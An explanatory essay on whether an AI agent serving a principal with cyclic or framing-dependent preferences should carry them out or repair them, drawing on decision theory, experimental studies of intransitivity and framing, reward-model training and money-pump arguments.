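# Should an AI agent carry out cyclic or framing-dependent human preferences, or repair them?

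## What does it mean to serve someone whose preferences do not fit together?

An AI agent is a computer system that makes choices and acts on somebody's behalf. It may search for a flat, buy insurance or trade on a market. Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and whoever does it the agent, and AI researchers use both words too. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the comparison using an employer and an employee. The employee would rather be at home with a beer, watching football, and economists study what pay, status or sanctions will get the employee to work.

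In that story the trouble comes from the agent's own wishes, but it can also come from the principal's. Even an agent with no wishes of its own will struggle to serve a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or whose choice between two options changes with their wording. The agent can follow each preference as stated, or it can first make the preferences consistent and follow the result, which means acting on preferences the principal never stated.

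### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which an individual or a group can hold. In the usual notation, A ≻ B means the holder strictly prefers A to B, and A ~ B means the holder is indifferent between them. By definition, nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once.

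Theorists usually add two conditions, and people can violate both. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.

Some violations of transitivity are mild. The encyclopedia gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. Cyclic preferences are the strongest form of intransitivity because every step is a strict preference (A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A), so an agent cannot dismiss any of the three as a tie.

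A utility function gives each option X a number u(X). It represents a person's preferences if u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. This is convenient for anyone who builds an agent, since the agent then only has to look for the highest number. For cyclic preferences no such function exists, and one line shows it:

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) > u(A), which is impossible.

Columbia University's lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive.

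Some philosophers think that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. Donald Davidson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, compared preference with length, arguing that we could not make sense of either relation if it ran in a circle. On this view, a person's cyclic rankings are not preferences. That may be right about the word, but it does little to help the agent, which still has to act on its principal's three answers.

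### A tenant and three flats

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to find a flat, and three remain on the list. The tenant compares them two at a time:

- A is better than B, and the tenant would pay up to €300 to have A instead of B.
- B is better than C, by up to €200.
- C is better than A, by up to €100.

Each amount is a single payment on top of the rent. A tenant could give these answers without being confused or careless. Suppose the flats differ as follows.

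| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lowest | middling | smallest |
| B | highest | shortest | middling |
| C | middling | longest | largest |

In each comparison the tenant decides by the widest difference and ignores the other two. Between A and B the widest difference is the rent, which favours A. Between B and C it is the commute, which favours B. Between C and A it is the size, which favours C. A critic could object that the two ignored differences favour the other flat every time. Still, the tenant could give a friend a reason for each judgement.

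In an example from Schumm (1987), retold in the encyclopedia, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer decides one comparison by the red balls, another by the green and the last by the blue, and the resulting preferences form a cycle. More generally, Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining a person's rankings on separate attributes can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and always produce a complete and transitive overall ranking. So a tenant who can rank flats by rent, by commute and by size may still have no complete and transitive ranking of the flats overall.

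The euro amounts allow a stricter test than a search for cycles. If each flat had a fixed value in euros to the tenant, A would be worth €300 more than B and B €200 more than C, so A would be worth €500 more than C. But the tenant prefers C to A by €100. The amounts around the cycle add up to 300 + 200 + 100 = €600, but with fixed values they would always add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same test to the scores that developers use in training AI models. It calls the total a cycle sum, and if the sum isn't zero, no single set of scores can reproduce the preferences. The sum can be nonzero even when the preferences contain no cycle. If the tenant had preferred A to C by €100, the flats would rank A, B, C, but the sum would be 300 + 200 − 100 = €400, so no fixed euro values would fit.

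When only two flats are available, the agent can choose the one the tenant prefers. When all three are available, two standard rules fail to identify a choice. One is to choose an option that is at least as good as every other, and the other is to choose an option to which the principal prefers nothing else. No flat qualifies under either rule because the tenant's preferences form a cycle, so for each flat there is another the tenant prefers. The tenant might well pick one if shown all three together, but nobody can work out which from the pairwise answers.

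### A traveller and one insurance policy

A traveller has paid for a trip and is considering cancellation cover. When the seller describes the cover as a way to avoid losing the fare, it is worth €60 to the traveller. When the seller describes it as a way to secure a refund, it is worth €40. The policy pays the same sum in the same circumstances under both descriptions. At €50, the traveller buys the cover under the first description and declines it under the second. Preferences that change with how someone presents the options are framing-dependent.

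The traveller's problem differs from the tenant's. "Cover against a loss" and "cover for a gain" describe the same option, yet the traveller prefers it to €50 under one description and prefers €50 to it under the other. This breaks the most basic condition on strict preference. If we counted the two descriptions as separate options, the traveller's ranking would be transitive, with the €50 in between. An agent trying to do what the traveller would do must therefore first choose a description. If it uses the wording on the seller's website, the seller has in effect made the traveller's choice.

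A traveller who says €60 every time to one wording and €40 every time to the other is not making random errors. AI researchers often model people roughly as choosing the better option most of the time and making random mistakes, which would make the two figures noisy readings of a true value of about €50. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that framing effects are systematic, so such a model misses them. There may also be no true value to find. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, partly from the wording of the question.

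Two other conditions can look like a cycle from outside. One is a missing preference, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone may be unable to say whether they would rather stay poor in a democracy or move to a rich country without political freedom. The tenant, by contrast, has a definite answer for every pair. The other condition is a change of mind, where one preference replaces another over time, whereas the tenant holds all three preferences at once. *Consistencies as meta preferences* shows how an observer could easily confuse a change of mind with a cycle. Someone who keeps paying to travel between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose seems to be going in circles, but the trips make sense if they live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and spend weekends in San Jose.

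### When the principal is a group

Suppose now that three flatmates look at the same three flats, and that each of them has a complete and transitive ranking.

| Flatmate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

They vote on two flats at a time. Flatmates 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Flatmates 1 and 2 put B above C, and flatmates 2 and 3 put C above A. The majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered it in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Condorcet also argued forcefully that a voting method should ignore any voter whose own preferences are cyclic. That doesn't help here, because none of the flatmates has cyclic preferences.

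An agent that works for the three flatmates cannot blame the cycle on anyone's faulty reasoning, and it cannot find a flat that will stay chosen. Schwartz observes in *Cycles and Social Choice* that, whatever the outcome, some voters have the power to reject it for something they like more. If the agent rents A, for example, flatmates 2 and 3 would together vote to swap it for C.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two sources of cycles in language models' training data. One is trade-offs among several attributes, as with the tenant, and the other is disagreement among the people who supply the judgements, as with the flatmates.

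### Why AI alignment meets the problem

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Much of the field has made the vague word "values" precise by talking about preferences. In the account that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference matching, a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. They note that this account usually assumes a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. No such function can represent the tenant's preferences, so a system told to maximise it would have nothing to maximise.

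A common way of training language models, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), relies on this assumption. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give every answer a single score, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. These scores are a utility function, so they cannot represent cyclic preferences. When the annotators disagree with one another, fitting the scores also amounts to choosing a voting rule, even if the developers think of it as estimation.

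Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people often know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. They think problems begin with assistants that work across many areas of a person's life. The examples of the tenant and the traveller suggest that problems can also arise in narrow tasks. The tenant weighs rent against size differently from one pair of flats to the next, and the price the traveller will pay for insurance changes with the wording.

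Russell proposes that the machine should help people to realise their "overall preference structure", about which it has only partial information. A machine that treats its information as incomplete has a reason to observe people, ask their permission and let them switch it off. This is a good way to handle missing information, but the tenant's agent may have exact information about all three comparisons and all three amounts and still be unable to determine which flat to rent.

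### Four policies

There are four things an agent could do for such a principal.

The agent could execute the preferences by doing what the principal would do in each choice and under each description. For the tenant it takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and for the traveller it buys the cover at €50 only when the offer mentions a loss. This is close to aligning the agent with the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, one of six possible targets for alignment that Gabriel (2020) distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. The other five are instructions, intentions, informed preferences, interests and values. The standard worry is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the trader but together leave the trader with the starting goods and less money. Gustafsson (2022) examines it at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

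The agent could repair the preferences by replacing them with a transitive set that does not depend on how the options are described, then act on that set. Some authors call this coherentization. The agent might drop the tenant's weakest preference, C over A, and settle on one price for the traveller's cover. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* proposes finding a mathematical form that can represent any inconsistent preferences, then converting them into consistent ones. After that, the agent can either tell the person about the inconsistency and its best resolution or act on the new preferences. This choice matters a good deal because a person who is told about a repair can refuse it. Gabriel's informed preferences, those a person would have if rational and well informed, come closest to this policy. Gabriel notes the drawback that someone has to apply a "corrective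 lens or filter" to the preferences people actually show.

The agent could also leave the cycle as it is and choose without ranking the options. One method, called a maximal lottery, is to draw lots among the three flats, with the probabilities set so that the tenant prefers no other set of probabilities. This suits the tenant better than the traveller, whose problem is that a single option has two prices.

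Finally, the agent could ask the person. Russell describes a machine that checks "with the boss" before it acts, and a person who learns of a conflict may be able to resolve it. But the tenant has already answered three questions, and those answers created the difficulty. The traveller's answer depends on how the agent words the question.

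## How often are people's preferences cyclic or dependent on framing?

Real people sometimes answer as the tenant and the traveller do. Researchers have looked for cyclic preferences since the 1950s and still disagree about how many people have them. They disagree much less about framing effects, which are large and easy to reproduce.

### Experiments that produced cycles

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose, two at a time, among three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. As with the tenant's flats, each candidate came first on one quality, second on another and last on the third. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the direction that results from always choosing the candidate who is better on two of the three qualities. A tenant who used this rule would also have cyclic preferences, but the opposite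 way, preferring B to A, C to B and A to C.

Each student answered each question only once, so May could not tell a settled preference from a passing one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) counted a person as preferring x to y only if they chose x more than half the time over many repetitions. By that standard, May's study and several later ones had found no significant violation of transitivity, so Tversky designed gambles that he expected to produce one.

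| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The chance differs by just 1/24 between neighbouring gambles, which is hard to see, so a person may ignore it and take the bigger prize. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chance is 29% for a and 46% for e, a difference big enough to see, so the same person may go by the chance and choose e over a.

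Tversky tested the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates, picked the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

How often students showed the pattern depended a good deal on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 showed it with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he shrank the steps in prize. He designed the study to find out whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, not to measure how common they are.

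Tversky also studied people who compare two options attribute by attribute, give each difference a weight that depends on its size, and add up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if every weight is proportional to the difference. If a rent gap twice as wide counts for more than twice as much, some set of flats will produce a cycle. The tenant, who looks only at the widest gap, is an extreme case of this.

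In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) tested regret theory, which predicts the direction of the cycles. According to the theory, people choosing between two gambles think about how they will feel if the other one turns out better, and large gaps between the two payoffs weigh disproportionately. Here is one of the sets of gambles, in which a numbered ticket decides the payment.

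| Gamble | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Middle bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure thing | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Someone who takes the sure thing over the long shot may miss out on £14, the widest gap in the table. The theory therefore allows a person to prefer the middle bet to the long shot, the sure thing to the middle bet, and the long shot to the sure thing. It rules out the opposite cycle. (The tenant's cycle runs in the predicted direction too, with rent, commute and size in place of the tickets.)

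Two hundred people each faced five such sets, with real money at stake and the chance to go back and change their answers. Between 14% and 29% of the responses to each set were cyclic. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled.

### Why one observed cycle proves little

Take a person who truly ranks A over B over C but gives the wrong answer to any question with probability e. The chance that the three answers form a cycle is

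(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The first term is the probability of a slip on A against C alone, and the second is the probability of slips on both of the other pairs. Someone with consistent preferences who makes a mistake on 10% of answers produces a cycle 9% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer produces one 25% of the time, about as often as people did in the 1991 experiment.

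Loomes and colleagues therefore relied on the direction of the cycles, arguing that errors should produce both directions equally often. That holds only if people's underlying rankings are evenly spread, which they may not have been. For the gambles in the table above, 63 of 100 people gave a consistent ranking that is one error away from the predicted cycle, while 19 gave one that is one error away from the opposite cycle. Errors alone would then favour the predicted direction by about three to one. In fact, 16 people showed the predicted cycle and two showed the opposite one, a higher ratio than this rough calculation explains, though both numbers are small.

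Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences plus errors could fit the answers. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that some of the estimated error rates exceeded 25%.

### How many people are truly intransitive?

Repeating the questions doesn't by itself show whether someone's preferences are cyclic, because people's tastes can vary from one day to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but over a term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The cycle arises in the same way as in the flatmates' vote, with three days in place of three voters.

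Their test asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. If P(x,y) is the share of occasions on which the person picks x over y, every such mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A person with shares of 90%, 90% and 70% fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though that person looks more consistent.

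When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight students, only one failed significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people not selected for signs of intransitivity. They updated the prizes, added two more sets of gambles, and presented each pair 20 times. One person failed significantly, on two of the three sets. Two failures in 54 tests is about what chance alone would give at the usual 5% threshold.

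But the test can miss real cycles, because it averages the answers for each pair separately and so loses the record of which answers were given together. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of a person who cycles one way on 66 occasions and the other way on 34. Every set of answers is intransitive, yet the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, so the person passes.

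Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, estimates error rates from repeated questions. The experimenter asks each question twice in the same session and assumes that the person's true preferences stay fixed during it. If the two answers differ, exactly one must be an error, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, for example, the error rate is 10%. The experimenter can then calculate how many cycles errors alone would produce and check whether people show more. A cycle that a person repeats within a session is especially strong evidence of a truly cyclic preference.

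The two sides disagree about method but reach similar conclusions. Birnbaum calls the evidence against transitivity "underwhelming". *Risky decision making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) applied the model to gambles that should have produced cycles and found very few people, if any, with truly intransitive preferences. It also reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed, with only a few people showing it.

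Other researchers still find cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, reported evidence of intransitive preferences among lotteries designed around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal chances: the first pays €2, €4 or €9; the second €1, €6 or €8; and the third €3, €5 or €7. Each averages €5. If all three are drawn independently, the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more from each pair will therefore cycle. Birnbaum later attributed Butler and Pogrebna's evidence to a mixture of changing preferences and errors.

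*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to try to distinguish cyclic preferences from errors. People decide more slowly, and make more errors, when two options seem nearly equal to them, so if a cycle came from errors, at least one of its choices should tend to be slow. The paper's criterion accepts that a person prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. The paper applies this criterion to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 people, who had made each choice many times.

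For many sets of options, the criterion was inconclusive on at least one pair. Where it was conclusive on every pair, preferences were cyclic in 19% of cases in the first experiment and 14% in the second, on average across people. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and random noise can explain these cycles, but this depends on their assumption that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger. The data for some individual cases are also limited. In one cycle they present as genuine, the person made the least consistent of the three choices only 60% of the time over 20 repetitions.

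These figures conflict less than they seem to with the one failure in 18 people, because the studies counted different things. Regenwetter and colleagues counted people whose choices no mixture of rankings could explain, which is a demanding standard for failure. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted sets of options, and a person may cycle on a few sets but be consistent on the rest. Nobody has a good estimate for everyday decisions. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) cites a study in which more than 65% of consumers in a Spanish spending survey failed a test of transitivity, but households' tastes and needs can change between purchases.

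Cycles can arise even when a person cares which option wins. The options in laboratory studies do tend to be close in overall value. Tversky's best gamble, for example, was worth 37 cents more than the worst, on average. But in the typical cycle in the response-time data, the person still had a definite preference in each pair, quickly making a chain of small trade-offs and then undoing them in one large step.

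### How large are framing effects?

How the options are displayed affects cycles. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* reports that regret-type cycles were more frequent, and leaned more strongly in the predicted direction, when people saw the gambles side by side in a table than when they read a separate description of each.

A change of description can also reverse a choice that has a right answer. Imagine two urns, each with 100 tickets:

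- The first has 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12.
- The second has 85 tickets worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12.

The first gamble is better because, if you line up each gamble's tickets from best to worst, it never pays less than the second and sometimes pays more. Birnbaum and colleagues report that about 70% of undergraduates chose the second when given gambles of this kind. When the experimenter listed the same tickets in four matching groups, so that $96 was paired with $90 and $14 with $12, only about 10% chose the second.

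The best-known framing experiment has no right answer of this sort. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first version 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. Each person saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have changed their choice with the wording.

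Later replications found a smaller but still substantial effect. The Many Labs project of 2014 gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. If choices centre on an even split, about 62% of people would choose a given option under one framing and 38% under the other, so at least 24% or so would switch. Some of the effect may arise because "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", in which case the two versions aren't quite equivalent. That ambiguity can't explain the urn results, though, because the experimenter listed every ticket.

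Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence concerns defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had started to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, instead of leaving them to sign up. Employees could still leave the plan at any time. Under automatic enrolment 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. Framing in the strict sense can't explain all of the 37-point difference, since filling in a form takes effort and some employees probably read the default as advice. Even so, the default would affect what an agent infers about its principal's wishes from past choices.

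### What an agent would meet

An agent should therefore expect framing effects often and stable cycles rarely. If the tenant's three answers form a cycle, the agent should first suspect a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people have truly cyclic preferences over a given set of options and that everyone answers 10% of questions wrongly. The probability that a cycle is real is then only about 30% after one round of questions. It rises to about 80% if the tenant gives the same cycle in a second round, provided the tenant is not simply repeating remembered answers. The agent should ask again, because a second round is much less trouble than renting the wrong flat.

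Repetition does nothing for the traveller, whose two prices would stay as they are.

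## How can others exploit an agent that carries out such preferences?

Suppose the tenant has confirmed all three answers and the agent simply carries them out. The agent has reserved flat A, and a broker who controls the other two flats lets people swap reservations for a fee. The broker offers C in exchange for A and €99. The tenant would pay up to €100 for that swap, so the agent accepts. It accepts the next two offers for the same reason.

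| Swap | Most the tenant would pay | Fee | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | €100 | €99 | €99 |
| C for B | €200 | €199 | €298 |
| B for A | €300 | €299 | €597 |

The tenant has A again and €597 less. The broker has B and C again and can start another round. If the fees are closer to the tenant's limits, the loss per round approaches €600, the cycle sum of the tenant's preferences. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described such a scheme in 1955.

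### What the broker relies on

The pump needs four things:

- At every step there is a fee low enough that the tenant still prefers the swap.
- The broker can keep making offers, and the tenant's preferences stay the same in the meantime.
- The agent ignores what it held earlier.
- The agent does not look ahead.

Someone could dispute the fee. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another does so by some margin, so some payment, perhaps a tiny one, will always leave the preference intact. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* denies this, because even one cent may be too much for some people. The broker could ask for a small chance of a payment instead, but no physical device can produce arbitrarily small chances. The post concedes that a person with such preferences would be almost indistinguishable from someone indifferent between the options.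 The objection doesn't help the tenant, who has named amounts of €100 and more.

Another objection is that the tenant gains from every trade, because the tenant values each swap at €1 more than its fee. But after three swaps the tenant has the original flat again and has paid three fees. The fees would buy something if the tenant spent a pleasant week in each flat along the way.

A defender might still say that A after three swaps is a different outcome from A at the start. Gustafsson replies that if people could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. On this view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally care about the difference.

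### An agent that looks ahead

Anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, so philosophers who use money pumps to criticise cyclic preferences suppose that the agent knows all the offers in advance. The agent can then use backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer, using that to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the first.

This defeats the simple pump. If the agent held B, it would pay €299 for A. Accepting B would therefore lead to A at a total cost of €597, while refusing B would leave the tenant with C at a cost of €99. The tenant prefers C to A even at the same price, so the agent would refuse B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between C for €99 and A for nothing. The tenant prefers C, so the agent makes that one swap and stops.

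Many philosophers thought this reply was sufficient until Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), showed how a persistent broker could overcome it. The broker makes exactly three offers, repeating any the agent refuses. The decision tree has seven forks, one at the first offer, two at the second and four at the third, but the result depends only on how many offers the agent accepts.

| Offers accepted | Flat | Total paid |
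|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | €0 |
| 1 | C | €99 |
| 2 | B | €298 |
| 3 | A | €597 |

The tenant prefers each row to the one above it. Accepting the third offer moves the tenant down a row regardless of the earlier choices, so the agent would accept it. The agent knows this at the second offer, so it again chooses between a row and the one below, and would accept. At the first offer it expects to accept both later ones, so refusing would lead to B for €298 and accepting to A for €597. The tenant would pay up to €300 more for A than for B, and the difference is €299, so the agent accepts.

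The agent ends up with the bottom row, although the tenant would much rather have the top one. It could have kept A for free by refusing three times, but it correctly predicts that it would not do so. An agent that could commit to a plan would avoid this. Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with any number of offers, as long as the fees never reverse the tenant's preferences.

This argument has a gap because it assumes that the agent would still trust itself to choose well after making a mistake. An agent that had refused the first offer, contrary to its own reasoning, might well doubt what it would do at the third. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) closes the gap with the "upfront money pump". The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. In the paper's version only the first offer costs money, but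 with the tenant's figures the broker can charge for all three.

| Order | Offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A and pay €597 |
| 2 | Swap A for B and pay €298 |
| 3 | Swap A for C and pay €99 |

If the agent reached the last offer, it would choose C for €99 over A for nothing. Knowing this, it would accept the earlier offer of B for €298, because the tenant would pay €200 more for B than for C and B costs only €199 more. So if the agent refuses to pay €597 at the start, it will end up with B for €298. The tenant would rather have A for €597, so the agent pays the broker that amount to leave.

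Here the agent only has to trust itself at points it could reach without making a mistake. Suppose it could sensibly refuse the first two offers. It would then expect to take C at the end, but it would prefer to have taken B at the second offer, so refusing B would be a mistake. Now suppose it could sensibly refuse only the first offer. It would then take B, but it would prefer to have paid to keep A, so refusing the first offer would also be a mistake.

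The broker can also make the list longer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version with one-cent steps that extracts just over a million dollars, provided the preferences hold at every one-cent difference. At the tenant's rate of €597 for three offers, about 5,000 offers would extract a million euros. A real tenant, though, would stop being willing to pay €300 for a lower rent well before then.

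Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) describes a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers to swap her vanilla and some money for strawberry, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla. Each trade gives her a collection she prefers, whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three and ends up with a pint of each again and less money. The pump works only if her preferences between flavours stay the same however much she owns, and her decision on one trade doesn't influence the others. It could work on an agent that stocks a kitchen, but not on one that needs a single flat.

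### Pumps that may fail, and preferences without a cycle

The tenant's pumps are what Gustafsson calls forcing, because an agent following the tenant's preferences must accept at every step. In a non-forcing pump, the agent may accept at every step but is free to refuse at one or more of them. For example, another tenant might be unable to compare flats A and B, even when one comes with a €10 fee. The broker offers to swap the tenant's flat A for B, then offers to swap back for €10. An agent with no reason to refuse either offer may accept both and lose €10. It may also stop at B, in which case the broker earns no fee. If the agent tossed a coin each time, it would accept both offers a quarter of the time. A cautious agent can refuse the first swap because it might lead to a pointless payment, but Gustafsson constructs a longer, forcing pump that exploits this caution.

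Preferences can also be intransitive without a strict cycle. A tenant might be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, because the differences are too small to matter, but be willing to pay up to €100 to have A instead of C. A broker could pay this tenant €5 to move from A to B and another €5 to move from B to C, then charge €99 for the move back to A, making a profit of €89.

That works only if €5 is enough to break a tie. Someone who doesn't care about small differences between flats may not care about €5 either. Gustafsson uses a similar method, making one option slightly worse to break the tie, and admits that the method partly assumes the transitivity it is meant to defend.

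In 2010, Gustafsson proposed another method, which uses lotteries. Suppose the broker sells three tickets, and a die roll decides which flat each ticket wins.

| Ticket | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Y is never worse than X and sometimes better. On a roll of 1 to 4 the tenant is indifferent between the flats the two tickets bring, and on a 5 or 6 Y brings A, which the tenant prefers to the C that X brings. In the same way, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z. The tenant had no strict cycle over flats but has one over tickets, so the broker can now run an ordinary money pump. This works only if the agent compares the tickets roll by roll. Each ticket gives every flat a one-in-three chance, so an agent that looked only at the odds would treat all three as identical.

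Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the reasoning but argues that it does not always apply. An agent that distrusts the die and thinks one result impossible may have no cycle. More seriously, a person's preferences may depend on the events that settle the lottery. Mongin's example is a climber choosing among three mountains, who will find them all dull if very fit and all horrendous if unfit, and so will be indifferent in both cases. The climber prefers one mountain to another only at middling fitness. If fitness decides the lottery, just one of the three comparisons between tickets yields a strict preference, and the cycle disappears. Mongin argues that using a coloured wheel instead of fitness does not remove the problem, because the climber is still unsure about fitness whatever the colour.

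Some money pumps don't require intransitive preferences. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that people who avoid or seek out bets with unknown odds can also be exploited.

### Pumping the traveller

Exploiting the traveller takes two descriptions of the same cancellation cover, rather than three flats. A seller first describes the cover as a way to avoid losing the fare and asks €59. Described that way, it is worth €60 to the traveller, so the agent buys. The seller then describes it as a way to secure a refund and offers €41. It is now worth €40 to the traveller, so the agent sells. The traveller has no cover and is €18 poorer. After ten rounds the loss is €180, and at prices of exactly €60 and €40 it would be €20 a round.

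Few insurers buy policies back, but one that allowed cancellation for a partial refund could exploit the agent in the same way. The exploit also requires the agent to adopt whichever description it last received. If the agent looked ahead, it would see that buying the policy leads only to a loss of €18, and it would refuse.

Looking ahead doesn't protect the agent if the seller demands payment upfront, though. The seller could start with the refund description and ask for €18 not to go on to describe the cover as protection against a loss and offer it for €59. The agent predicts that it would buy the cover if it heard the second description. Under the refund description it values the cover at only €40, so paying €18 to avoid overpaying by €19 seems worthwhile. The traveller could have refused both offers and paid nothing.

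Psychologists have studied a similar pump that exploits preference reversals, in which a person's choices and selling prices rank the same options in opposite orders. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes a person who chooses a lottery ticket that will probably win over one with a bigger prize, but asks $3 to sell the likely winner and $5 to sell the big-prize ticket. A trader can sell the person the big-prize ticket for $5, exchange it for the likely winner, and buy that back for $3. The person then has no ticket and has lost $2.

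### Do pumps happen outside philosophy?

Gustafsson argues that preferences are irrational if they would force a person into a pointless loss in some possible situation, however rare, though he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. Rabinowicz doubts this argument, because a person may still have good grounds for preferences that make them exploitable, such as real trade-offs between several attributes.

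Someone deciding how an agent should behave doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does need to know how likely the loss is. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) compares the money pump to the possibility of being attacked, which isn't a good reason never to go outside. The decision also depends on the drawbacks of becoming consistent.

Clear cases of money pumping are hard to find. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature on money pumps and intransitivity, and none of the 107 articles they found showed others continually exploiting a person through intransitive choices among three or more options. Of the 1,036 articles they looked through on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money.

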